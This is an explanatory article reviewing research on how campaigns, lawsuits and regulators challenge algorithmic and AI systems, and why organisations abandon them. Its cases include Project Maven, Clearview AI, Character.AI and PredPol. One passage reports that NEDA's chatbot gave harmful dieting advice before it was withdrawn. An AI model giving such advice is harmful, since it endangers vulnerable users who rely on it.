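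The third factor is how much the institution would lose by giving way, and whether it has an alternative. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire the following year. Google employees have also protested since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. The contract bars the companies from withdrawing services under boycott pressure, and it remains in force. The comparison is useful because the company is the same and the protests were similar, although the politics and the money were different.

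In other cases, the outcome depends on whether an institution can enforce its decisions. Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated datasets because an American court had authority over it. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have imposed penalties totaling €95.7 million on Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that the authorities have no jurisdiction over an American company.

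The last factor is framing, because people who want a change to the whole system usually have to connect separate cases into a pattern.

Pi and colleagues add that one factor cannot make up for another, and that the most important factor changes over time, from traceable harm at first to enforcement after a victory. Idaho, for example, settled a lawsuit over its care budgets in 2017, but in March 2025 a court held the state in contempt for its delays. This account is plausible, but the researchers drew the factors from the same 43 cases that the factors are supposed to explain. Nobody has yet tested whether the factors predict the outcome of new disputes.

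### When harm is still only expected

Coalitions and publicity achieved little in São Paulo, in Project Nimbus or with the letter calling for a pause. Pi and colleagues give two reasons. Most of the harm was still to come, so the challengers could not point to people the system had already hurt, and the institutions felt little urgency. The demands also threatened central interests: an investment in public security, a binding contract and the AI industry's commercial plans. Either problem might have been manageable alone, but together they let institutions refuse such demands by saying that no harm had happened. The researchers suggest that challengers in such cases first build up evidence and procedural safeguards, for instance through coordinated requests for government records.

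Three cases are weak support for a general rule, and the same collection contains exceptions. In May 2019 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted eight to one to ban city agencies from using face recognition, before its use had become widespread. A New Zealand minister stopped a planned system for predicting which children were at risk. In both places, officials with authority over the intended users could reject the system, and public services did not yet depend on it. São Paulo's metro had already paid for its system and argued that giving it up would cost more than keeping it. Relying on expected harm therefore seems to weaken a challenge mainly once an institution has committed itself to a system. San Francisco's victory was only partly secure, since voters loosened the controls on police technology in 2024.

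### From one decision to the rule behind it

Challengers contested a system's outputs in 15 of the 43 cases, and in 12 of those they also contested something broader. The codes do not show which complaint came first, but Pi and colleagues say that disputes often begin with a harmful result. A person who has lost something can usually sue or complain, and the organisation then has to explain what happened. The explanation may reveal a rule that affected many others, who can join the dispute.

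In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a company that lets people talk to invented characters. Other families also sued, and public-interest groups coordinated the cases. The families linked their separate losses to the way the service worked for children in general. A year after the first lawsuit, before the individual cases had finished, the company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18.

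Arkansas interrupted this process by making exceptions for individual claimants while resisting a change to its algorithm. C's record is correct, so C has no error with which to start the process.

### Why organisations abandon systems

Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems that Johnson and colleagues studied. The researchers divide the process into six phases that may repeat or overlap: discovery of the system or its harm, diagnosis, dissemination of the criticism, dialogue with the owner, decision, and "death", which covers what happens after the system ends. Most owners that abandoned a system chose to. Courts and regulators could force the others to, but this took much longer, often years.

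Institutions withdrew consumer products fastest. NEDA withdrew its chatbot two days after a user's screenshots of its dieting advice went viral. Systems lasted longer when officials used them without the knowledge of the people affected, or when other procedures depended on them. Early notice could help, as it may have in Missouri. The state published a planned formula for home care before using it, and nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that outsiders could estimate its effects. Missouri delayed the change, and when it switched in 2024, the losses were smaller than critics had first projected.

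Johnson and colleagues found that when an owner clearly stated what a system was meant to achieve, campaigners could sometimes organise successfully against that aim. They therefore want owners to publish their systems' aims.

Richards and colleagues studied public responses to harm rather than abandonment, and one of their results seems to contradict the point about traceable harm. The same organisation had built and run the system in 45% of the 962 incidents in their database, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a response. A response was therefore no more likely when it was clear whom to blame. However, most of the 163 responses were reactions from victims, lawmakers and others, or remarks that journalists had obtained, and only five were official statements of the kind the database's editors had wanted. The two results are compatible if identifying an organisation helps mainly when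 someone can also compel it to act. Agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pi and colleagues took many of their cases from the other two.

Organisations can also abandon a system for reasons that have little to do with its critics. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned systems from another incident database and surveyed people who work on AI. Ethical concerns and protests led organisations to abandon systems, but so did cost, poor data, lost support from managers, or a target they could not measure. When an organisation drops a system after a campaign, the campaign may have been only one cause.

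A campaign that brings down a system may still leave its aim in place. After Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, the company changed its name and kept its other customers. Most of the system owners Johnson and colleagues studied did not reopen past decisions, so employers did not review job applications that a discarded system had rejected. Pi and colleagues also count Facebook's pause of a planned Instagram for children as abandonment, although American states are still suing over what the company's existing algorithms do to children.
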